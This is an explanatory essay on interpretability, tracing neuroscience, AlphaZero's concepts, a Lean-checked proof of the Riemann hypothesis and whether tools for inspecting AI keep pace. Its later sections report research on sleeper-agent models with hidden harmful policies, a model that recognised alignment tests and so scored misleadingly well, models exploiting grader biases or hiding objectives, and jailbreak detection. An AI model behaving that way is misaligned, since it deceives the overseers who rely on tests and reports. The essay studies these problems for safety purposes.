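Still, the fly's visual system is much larger than the worm's entire brain, and researchers can predict it better. Repetition mattered more than size, as it did with the modular addition networks. The fly's visual system consists of hundreds of nearly identical columns, one for each point in the fly's view, so an account of one column covers them all. Researchers also know what the motion pathways are for. Most of the worm's neurons, by contrast, belong to types with only a few members, and many take part in several behaviours.

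### Neurons that respond to mixtures

The best biological argument for opacity concerns neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and switching between tasks. Many of these neurons respond to odd combinations, such as one picture during one task and a different picture during another. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues argued in 2013 that this *mixed selectivity* is useful to the animal.

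Suppose a monkey plays two games with pictures of faces and houses. In game A it should press a button when it sees a house, and in game B when it sees a face. One neuron is active during game B, another is active when the picture is a house, and a third is active only when the monkey sees a house in game B.

| Game | Picture | Game neuron | Picture neuron | Mixed neuron | Press? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
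| A | Face | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| A | House | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| B | Face | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| B | House | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

Now consider a neuron further along that adds up its inputs and triggers a press if the total is high enough. With only the game neuron and the picture neuron as inputs, it can't follow the rules. If game B is enough to trigger a press for a face, and a house is enough to trigger one in game A, then game B and a house together are more than enough. With the mixed neuron, the problem is easy:

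total = game + picture − 2 × mixed

This gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four rows, as required.

The advantage grows quickly with the number of variables an animal must consider. With two yes-or-no variables, there are 16 possible rules for when to press, and a neuron that receives each variable separately can implement 14 of them. With three variables it can implement 104 of 256 rules, and with four only 1,882 of 65,536, or less than 3%. If its inputs include neurons that respond to each combination of the variables, it can implement every rule, and learning a new one only requires changing the strength of the neuron's inputs.

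Rigotti's team analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order. In correct trials, the neurons' activity had the variety that mixing provides. Much of that variety disappeared when the monkeys made mistakes. This is only a correlation, but it suggests the monkeys needed the mixing to do the task.

Mixed selectivity is a reason to think that capability itself makes single neurons hard to read, and most of the evidence on artificial networks offers no such reason. Mixed selectivity would be useful even in a brain with neurons to spare, whereas superposition is a way to save space. David Robinson predicted that single units become harder to interpret as tasks get more complex, and he seems to have been right about this part of the brain.

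But Rigotti's team could still recover every aspect of the task from many neurons together, even after removing the information that individual neurons carried about it. The individual neurons look chaotic, but we can describe the population briefly and fairly usefully by saying that its neurons respond to varied combinations of the game and the picture. It helped that the researchers had designed the task and so knew what to look for. Nobody has a list of what to look for in the brain of an animal or a person going about an ordinary day.

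Mixing doesn't always make neurons hard to explain. In 2017, Le Chang and Doris Tsao published a strikingly simple account of how monkeys' brains represent faces. They described each face by 50 numbers, half for its shape and half for its appearance once the shape had been standardised, such as skin tone. They recorded 205 neurons in areas that respond to faces, and found that a simple sum predicted each neuron's activity well:

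activity = b + a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a₅₀f₅₀

The f's describe the face, and the a's are fixed for each neuron. Each neuron's response therefore depends on up to 50 properties of the face, but their contributions simply add together. The formula predicts that two faces can look completely different and still produce the same response in a neuron, provided the differences cancel out in the sum. Chang and Tsao made such faces, and the neurons behaved as predicted. They also ran the calculation backwards to reconstruct a recognisable picture of the face a monkey was looking at, so in this case one account supported both decoding and explanation.

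Chang and Tsao made sense of the faces such a neuron responds to by finding the right 50 numbers to describe a face. Before that, the list of faces was baffling, and the neuron was easily mistaken for a detector of particular people. Some neurons in the prefrontal cortex may look disordered because the right numbers haven't been found for them. Others may look disordered for a different reason, since the mixed neuron in the table responds to a combination that no sum of its parts can reproduce.

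### Stockings, photographs and reasons

People can't fill these gaps by reporting what goes on in their own heads. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. All four pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

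In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed volunteers pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the researchers used sleight of hand to give volunteers the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Volunteers noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to a feature, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen didn't have.

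Nisbett and Wilson found by experiment that position affected shoppers' choices, so they could explain those choices better than the shoppers could. An outside observer can therefore discover some causes of people's choices that the people themselves don't know about.

A fluent explanation doesn't prove good reasoning, in people or in machines. When Miles Turpin and colleagues biased language models towards an answer, the models gave other reasons for it, rather like the shoppers. But people's inability to explain themselves accurately is not a reason to accept poorer explanations from machines. People have long experience of how other people behave, and they share a similar brain, which gives them some grounds for trust even when someone's stated reasons are wrong. Neither applies to a new AI system. Researchers can also record everything inside an artificial network and repeat an experiment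 on it as often as they like, which no neuroscientist can do with a person.

### Triangles again

Von Neumann suggested that the wiring of the visual brain might be the simplest definition of what it means for one thing to look like another. Some parts of vision now have much shorter descriptions. Chang and Tsao's formula describes a face neuron with 51 numbers, but doesn't explain how the brain gets from the light entering the eye to the 50 properties of the face.

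Motion detection has an even shorter description. In the 1950s, Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt worked out from insects' behaviour how an eye could detect direction by comparing two neighbouring points:

motion = left(earlier) × right(now) − right(earlier) × left(now)

A bright spot moving from left to right reaches the left point first, so the first product is large and the result is positive. If the spot moves the other way, the result is negative. Researchers have since found that the neurons in a fly's eye do something more complicated, but the basic idea of comparing a delayed signal with a current one still holds.

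No such formula exists for recognising a husky, let alone for visual analogy in general. Trained networks give a rough upper limit on the length of description needed for part of this task. InceptionV1 sorts photographs nearly as accurately as a trained person, and its seven million parameters, printed 500 to a page, would fill about 35 volumes of 400 pages. Von Neumann had imagined thousands or millions of volumes. A description of the wiring in the visual areas of a human brain would have to cover billions of neurons, each with thousands of connections.

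So naming objects in photographs has a shorter description than the brain's wiring. But the network's 35 volumes don't explain the ability, since nobody could learn how to recognise a husky by reading them. They also cover only a small part of what von Neumann meant. A child can see a face in a cloud or recognise a triangle made only of shading, and researchers have not yet described how in terms much simpler than the brain or network that does it.

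## Do systems that outperform people use ideas people cannot follow?

Some of these systems use ideas that people can't follow yet, but nobody has shown that people never could. Four of the world's best chess players seem to have learned something from a program that plays far better than they do. This bears on the last part of Olah's curve, where concepts become increasingly alien above human level.

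### Tables and endless search

Around 1980, the British AI researcher Donald Michie pointed out that a program can be entirely correct and still teach people nothing. His example was the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook. Ken Thompson of Bell Labs had computed the best move for both sides in every such position and stored the results in a table of about four million entries. Van Emden and Vellino quote Michie's account of a 1977 test in Toronto in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*. The chess masters Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day played the queen's side against the table. Masters could ordinarily win this ending against any human opponent, but these two failed despite many attempts. They wanted to know the main ideas behind the defence but could not learn them from the program or from Thompson, because the table held only positions and moves.

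The opposite kind of program contains little more than the rules of chess and searches every continuation to the end of the game. People can understand why it works but can't carry it out themselves, because they lose track after a few moves. Other programs fall between the two, sorting positions into recognisable types or dividing the ending into stages with goals, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board.

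| Program | Can people understand why it works? | Can people carry it out? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete table | No | Yes, by looking up each position |
| Complete search | Yes | No |
| Rules about types of position and stages | Yes | Yes |

Michie called the range where both answers are yes the *human window*, and he thought important programs should stay inside it so people could supervise them. He cited a Dutch steel mill where operators were supposed to override a computer if it went wrong. They couldn't understand what it was doing, so they interfered when it was working well. After they learned not to interfere, they failed to step in when it went wrong.

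Thompson's table outplayed masters but contained no ideas, so the masters' failure to follow its play is not evidence that it used alien concepts. Tables work only for small problems. By one estimate, chess has about 10^50 legal positions, far too many to store. Van Emden and Vellino argue that for the queen-and-rook ending, the program with the lowest combined use of memory and computing time would probably be one of the intermediate kinds. If this holds more widely, capable systems with limited resources will tend to use something like concepts. But a program could save memory by using regularities that no player would recognise.

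### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, is a good test case because it learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for more than a hundred human concepts in the network, including whether a player is in check, whether a player still has both bishops, and how safe the king is. For each concept, they fitted a weighted sum of the network's activity to predict it in up to 100,000 positions from human games, then tested the weighted sum on other positions. They repeated this for every layer and for many stages of training.

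Many of the concepts could be predicted well, though usually not perfectly. For many, predictions were poor until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then improved rapidly. The network's evaluations came to depend first on the value of the pieces, and later on king safety and mobility. After 128,000 steps, the relative values it gave the pieces were close to those people use. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before he saw these results and described a similar order. The version at 16,000 steps valued pieces crudely, while later versions differed mainly in how well they evaluated attacks on the king.

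The result shows that a system can arrive at many human ideas without learning from people. It doesn't prove that the network uses every concept that can be decoded from it.

Some concepts became harder to read late in training. After about 100,000 steps, the later layers predicted the standard score for material less well, and predictions of a measure of threats declined similarly. Olah's curve predicts this decline for a system passing human level. However, both measures were formulas from Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and a network that judges threats better than the formula will also agree with it less. When McGrath and colleagues used an automatic method to split the network's activity into patterns, most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained.

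### Thirteen concepts and four grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that people might not have. They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, reasoning that whatever caused the difference was learned late and was probably complex.

In each position, AlphaZero's search picks one line of play and rejects others. The team looked for a pattern v in the network's activity that was at least as strong along the chosen line as along the rejected ones:

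v · z(chosen line, move t) ≥ v · z(rejected line, move t), for every move t

Here z is the list of activities in one layer, and the dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. Many patterns can satisfy these conditions, so they chose the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to involve few neurons.

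This produced many candidates, including some familiar ideas and some patterns that fitted only one position. To test whether a candidate could be taught, the team needed a student that could play chess but hadn't learned the idea. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time in positions typical of the idea. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. In the examples they report, it learned much faster than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

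A second filter tested whether each concept was new. The team collected the network's activity on 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from AlphaZero's own games, and kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it better than patterns from human games did. Choosing the student removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000.

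Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on 13 of the surviving concepts. They first attempted four puzzles per concept without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
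| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they suggest, though it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

What the players learned is less clear. Schut and colleagues accept that the lessons may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general. A control group that studied unrelated AlphaZero moves would have helped to rule this out, and the team used that comparison for the machine student. The players were also unusual. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, and Kramnik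 had already spent a long time studying AlphaZero. But players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned.

One puzzle illustrates such an idea. A grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour seems to waste time, but the pawn's advance weakens the position of Black's king. White can therefore sacrifice the queen several moves later and come out ahead, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmaster understood the idea after seeing the moves, and went from solving none of the four puzzles on this concept to solving two.

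So people can explain the individual moves but have no good account of the concept that connects the puzzles. Schut and colleagues describe it as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, and admit that this may miss much of it. The grandmasters learned from examples, as chess students often do, without being given a rule. Their improvement shows that people can learn an idea from inside a superhuman system, but it doesn't provide an explanation that someone could write down.

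### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis implies the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, but no paper. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

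A computer can certify such a proof because checking a step is much easier than understanding it. Every step in Lean must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and the checker only has to confirm that it does. Similarly, someone who knows how the pieces move can confirm that every move in a chess game was legal without understanding either player's plan. People still have to make sure that the last line states the right theorem and that the checker works.

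Volunteers did this within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they established:

- The hypothesis was already stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined the wording.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the statement in Mathlib.
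- Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with their own proof that they can't accept a false one, assuming standard set theory.

Claude's proofs about software are harder to interpret in one respect, because people have to decide what a program should do before they can prove that it does so. In this case, mathematicians had agreed long ago on the statement to be proved.

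A version with about 76,000 lines followed on 25 November. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports checks of both versions. At one line a second for eight hours a day, a person would need about 590 days to read the original and less than three to read the new one. The original was therefore more than 220 times longer than necessary, so the first form in which a machine produces an idea can be a poor guide to how complicated the idea is. Someone who read all 76,000 lines might still not understand them, because a step that Lean accepts in one line may need pages of explanation.

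So far, mathematicians understand the proof's outline better than its core. Within two days, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two further estimates that the guide proves from published theorems. It then reduces the main inequality to thirteen statements in the language of classical number theory, but doesn't prove any of them outright. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work explaining the proof's new ideas, and Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects this to take years.

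The proof seems to use familiar ideas. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and Alpöge had guided Claude's work for months. People may be unable to follow the proof mainly because it is long and new. Even if they come to understand every line, they will have explained the proof but not how Claude came up with it.

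On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page, human-written draft by Alessandro Masullo that also claimed to prove the hypothesis. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Mathematicians could trust Alpöge's proof without having read it, but being able to read Masullo's draft was not enough for them to trust it.

### Explaining a paper on camera

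Theoretical computer scientists already treat having results without understanding them as a practical problem. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, requires a video with every paper submitted for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes this requirement to AI, which has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem or the area. Someone who wrote such a paper probably couldn't answer basic questions about it, and the organisers want a meeting where people can learn from one another.

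STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the main ideas, the difficulties and how the proof overcomes them. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but a person has to give the talk, and it should reflect the authors' own understanding. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The conference also limits each author to five papers. Its public list shows 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years, but this count doesn't show how many authors understood their results.

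The rule is evidence that people now produce results they can't explain, but not that nobody could. An author who knew the area might be able to explain them, or might learn to.

### What the filters leave out

People have learned some of AlphaZero's newer ideas, at least well enough to find more of its moves. They can look up moves in Thompson's table, but they can learn only those moves from it unless someone first finds the patterns behind them.

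This record probably makes superhuman ideas look easier to follow than they are, because the ideas people find hardest to follow are the most likely to be left out. Schut and colleagues showed grandmasters only concepts that had passed a test of teachability, and STOC may reject a correct and important theorem if its authors can't explain it.

The size of this hidden remainder is unknown. The chess study discarded 97.6% of its candidate concepts, but that is not the share of AlphaZero's concepts that are alien, since many of the discarded candidates were presumably things that earlier versions already knew. The teachability test also used a machine as the student, so an idea could pass even if no person could learn it. The search could find only concepts that correspond to a simple weighted sum of activity, and it assumed that a single concept explained each plan. It would have missed an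 idea spread through the network in a more complicated way.

Some choices that look alien may also have no idea behind them. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared the resulting networks' replies to a common opening. Two of the networks put about 90% of their preference on a knight move, and the other two put nearly as much on a pawn move. Many experts consider the two moves equally good. Someone who studied only one of these networks might search for a deep reason behind a preference that was largely an accident of training.

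The five concepts on which the grandmasters failed to improve are the best candidates for ideas people cannot follow, because a machine student had passed the test on them. But the grandmasters had only about four puzzles per concept before and after the lessons, so their failure to improve could easily be chance. A larger study could give players more time and more examples of those five concepts, and check whether the ones they still fail to learn are the ones AlphaZero learned last.

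## Can the tools of inspection keep pace with the systems inspected?

The tools have improved quickly but have not kept pace with the most capable models. Researchers can now detect some specific problems in large models and describe parts of the models' internal activity in words. But no tool reliably finds most of a model's problems, and several of the newest tools are AI models whose answers people have to check.

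If a system's inspectability depends on the observer, as Ashby thought, then inspectability can fall because the system improved and the observer didn't. Hubinger explained the final drop in Olah's curve this way. He found it plausible that with an "amplified" overseer, roughly a person helped by AI, interpretability would instead keep rising or level off somewhere high.

Using an AI to understand a superhuman model is a good reply to the opacity claim, but the AI would also have to explain its understanding in terms people could follow, and people would need some reason to believe the explanation.

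### A target for 2027

In April 2025, Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Amodei thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems worked. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also bet strongly that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable diagnostic tool, an "MRI for AI", within five to ten years.

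With 2027 less than a month away, the first goal looks distant. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues conclude that current methods leave many behaviours unexplained, often work less well on unfamiliar inputs, and are hard to scale to frontier models. If "by 2027" meant the end of that year, Anthropic has another twelve months.

Nobody has a complete list of a model's problems, so researchers can't measure directly whether a tool detects most of them. Instead, they test tools on planted problems. Olah's team at OpenAI used an "auditing game", in which one researcher secretly altered a network, for example to make it classify pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another researcher had to find the change with interpretability tools alone, without seeing the network's mistakes. Amodei reports that Anthropic tried something similar with a language model. Several teams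 found the planted flaw, and some made good use of interpretability tools.

Barez and colleagues describe one very clear success in detecting a planted problem. Researchers had trained a "sleeper agent", a model that behaved normally when its prompt indicated the year 2023 and switched to a hidden harmful policy for 2024. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues recorded the model's activity after short exchanges in which it answered yes or no to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. They used the average difference between the "yes" and "no" activity as a direction to measure along. Given one prompt that triggered the hidden policy and one that didn't, this measurement ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. MacDiarmid's team thought it worked because the model's activity differed so much between the two kinds of prompt that many directions would separate them.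 A problem that nobody had planted might not stand out so clearly.

### Spotting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then tested whether the autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting from a model's activity whether a user was asking for something harmful. The usual method is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the numbers in the activity.

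The team compared this with probes that used only one or a few autoencoder features. They expected that a probe with a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data, and so would work better on new kinds of prompt.

They trained the probes for a 9-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 prompts. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, text designed to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words in a harmful question. The team then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training prompts.

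The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A single autoencoder feature couldn't separate even the training examples. Probes using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity than on the original, so the autoencoder seems to have discarded relevant information.

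In March 2025, the team announced that it was cutting back its work on autoencoders. Smith and colleagues didn't know whether the autoencoder had missed the concept of harmful intent or the model had no single concept of it. They did find autoencoders useful for noticing flaws in their data, such as differences in how the harmful and harmless prompts ended. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues got similar results on such jobs with simpler methods.

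Hendrycks and Hiscott, writing in AI Frontiers, cited DeepMind's announcement among their reasons for calling the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". They also cited saliency maps, the highlighted pictures that Rudin distrusted. Some of these maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values, so the maps can't have shown much of what the network had learned. Hendrycks and Hiscott's verdict is fair for such tools but too harsh for inspection in general. The linear probe that beat the autoencoders also reads internal activity, and it decodes harmful intent very well, though it doesn't explain how the model recognises that intent.

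By the end of 2025, DeepMind's team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, argued for choosing objective tasks connected to a concrete safety goal and judging methods by their performance on those tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives disappointment with the ambitious approach as one reason for the change, and adds that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over many steps.

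In the team's main example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity associated with that recognition and subtracted it while the model ran. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers learned that the 0% score was misleading, even though they had no full account of how the model recognised tests.

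### Questioning a model's activity

A newer approach, called LatentQA, is to train one model to answer questions about another's activity. Researchers give the target model a text, such as an instruction to reply with "triumphant hubris", and record the activity at the end of it. They also write a question about the text, along with the correct answer. A second model, often a copy of the first, then learns to answer from the recorded activity without seeing the text.

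Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on about a million examples. Besides questions about instructions, these included yes-or-no questions and the task of guessing the words just before or after the recorded ones. The question contains a placeholder, and the researchers add the recorded activity v to the oracle's own activity h at that point:

new h = h + (size of h ÷ size of v) × v

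The scaling gives every recording the same relative strength, whatever its source. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took about ten hours on one graphics card.

Karvonen and colleagues checked the answers using models with planted secrets. Some models gave hints about a word they would never say, and others followed a coded instruction without revealing it. A third group had learned facts about 100 fictional people, and the team recorded these models' activity while they read only a person's name.

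| Secret | Oracle correct | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forbidden word | 21% | 4% for the best earlier tool that reads activity |
| Coded instruction | 59% | 52% for the best earlier tool that reads activity |
| Facts about fictional people, open models | About 14% | About 5% for an untrained copy |
| Facts about fictional people, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 35% | About the same with narrower training |

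These are real gains, but the oracle still gets the forbidden word wrong about four times in five. Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often guesses wrongly and was not trained to express uncertainty. The three secret-keeping tasks included guessing a user's gender, and on one of the three, methods that only questioned the target model did better than the oracle.

An oracle can also be right for the wrong reason. It might reconstruct the text the target model was reading and answer from that, much as Tang's brain decoder relied partly on general knowledge of English. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that such models' answers often reflect their own knowledge instead of the target's activity. The fictional people are a good test of this because their favourite foods weren't in the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still describes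 this problem as an obstacle to evaluation, and proposes better training conversations and recordings from several layers at once.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a check that doesn't need a known answer. One model describes a sample of a language model's internal activity in words, and another tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. The closer the match, the more information the words must have carried. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the descriptions became more informative as the match improved, and the company has used the method when testing models before release. But a good match doesn't prove that the description is true, because training rewards descriptions that the second model can use, and the two models could come to rely on wording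 that misleads a human reader.

### Words a model is ready to say

The *Jacobian lens* tries to show which words a model's activity is preparing it to say, now or later. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They calculate how a tiny change to the activity in one layer would alter the final layer, both at the current word and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of such effects. They average the tables over a thousand texts to get one table, J, for each layer, and then use the model's own last step, W, to turn activity h into a score for every word:

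scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here "norm" is a standard rescaling. The averaging matters because a change might make the word "bridge" more likely in one text for some peculiar reason. If it does so across many texts, it probably has something to do with bridges.

When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the reply. It also showed that the model had detected a bug in some code.

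The team checked the lens by intervening on what it found. In one kind of test, they swapped the strengths of two concepts in the model's activity and changed nothing else. In another, they suppressed all the patterns that the lens reads. The model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning, so it seems to use these patterns. The team also tried the lens on models with planted faults. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit its graders' biases, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code.

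The lens works one token at a time, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to write. Barez and colleagues add that it is most informative in the middle layers, roughly 38% to 92% of the way through Sonnet 4.5. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the lens did worse than an older, simpler lens at all 11 layers tested in the small version of GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. This suggests that it may not work equally well on every model, but both versions are tiny by current standards, so the result doesn't show that the lens fails on Claude. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* also notes that the lens shows which concepts are present but little about how the model computes them. The lens is therefore a decoder, though there is better evidence than for most decoders that the model uses what it decodes.

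### Agents as investigators

AI agents can now choose and run interpretability experiments themselves. Barez and colleagues give the example of an agent studying a model that hides a gender bias. The agent could train a probe to find gender information in the model's activity, turn the probe into a pattern, and test whether adding or subtracting that pattern from the activity changes the model's answers. It could repeat this at every layer without a person's help.

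Karvonen's team tested an agent on six models that they had trained to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. They measured each model's activity on harmless prompts before and after this training and gave the difference to an oracle. The agent then formed a theory from the oracle's description. It averaged about 2 out of 5, a score that meant it could identify the subject of the training but not that anything was wrong with the model. Most models behaved normally outside that subject, so a higher score may not have been possible. A more specialised method scored the same but needed tuning for each task.

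Barez and colleagues also cite later work in which tools such as activation oracles gave agents no clear advantage. An agent can often learn a lot by asking the target model well-chosen questions and comparing its answers. So automation speeds up the investigation, but it is less clear that access to the model's internals improves the agent's conclusions.

### Can models report on themselves?

Inspection would be easier if models could describe their own internal states accurately. Jack Lindsey tested whether they can in experiments published in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* in October 2025. He added the pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's internal activity and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Because he had chosen the concept, he could check the model's answer. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about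 20% of the time, and it rarely reported one when he had added nothing. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, did best.

This is some evidence that stronger models describe themselves better, but it comes from one company's models and one artificial task. A success rate of 20% is too low for monitoring, even with few false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 has a real problem, and a model reports 20% of the real problems but also raises a false alarm in 1% of the other conversations. It would miss four problems out of five, and only about one alarm in 50 would be correct.

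Later results are mixed. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which models contradicted themselves when researchers rephrased a question, and tended to confirm whatever the question suggested. Other studies found that models trained to disclose hidden objectives could do so with high accuracy. How well a model reports on itself therefore seems to depend on its training as well as its capability. A model can also learn to tell its trainers what they want to hear.

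### Checking the explainer

In November 2026, the Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge had found with Claude. Its members didn't have to follow the argument, because mathematicians had agreed on the statement and a small program could check every step. An AI's explanation of a network has no such checker. Researchers can test parts of it, for example by removing a feature that an agent claims produces an answer and seeing whether the answer changes. But several explanations may pass the same tests. Barez and colleagues describe how, in 2023, researchers proposed one account of how small networks learn certain algebraic operations. A rival account followed in 2024, and a broader one covering both in 2025.

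Claims that something is absent are even harder to test, because a report that a model has no hidden aim doesn't identify a feature to remove. Barez and colleagues therefore reject self-reports as evidence of absence, and warn against concluding that a model has no mechanism for deception when most of its computation hasn't been examined.

One proposal is for people to review a random sample of automated explanations, perhaps 5%, and for researchers to plant features with known meanings to test whether the explainer identifies them correctly. For a million features, a 5% sample is 50,000 explanations, which would take one person about four working years to review at ten minutes each. An automated explainer can also repeat the same mistake across every feature it examines, and the mistake may persist if developers use its results to improve the next explainer.

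Barez and colleagues rate attempts to understand a model completely as hard to scale but robust to deception. They rate models that explain themselves as easy to scale but vulnerable to deception, and automated methods as moderately scalable but also vulnerable. If they are right, the methods that scale most easily to larger models are the least reliable when a model is deceptive.
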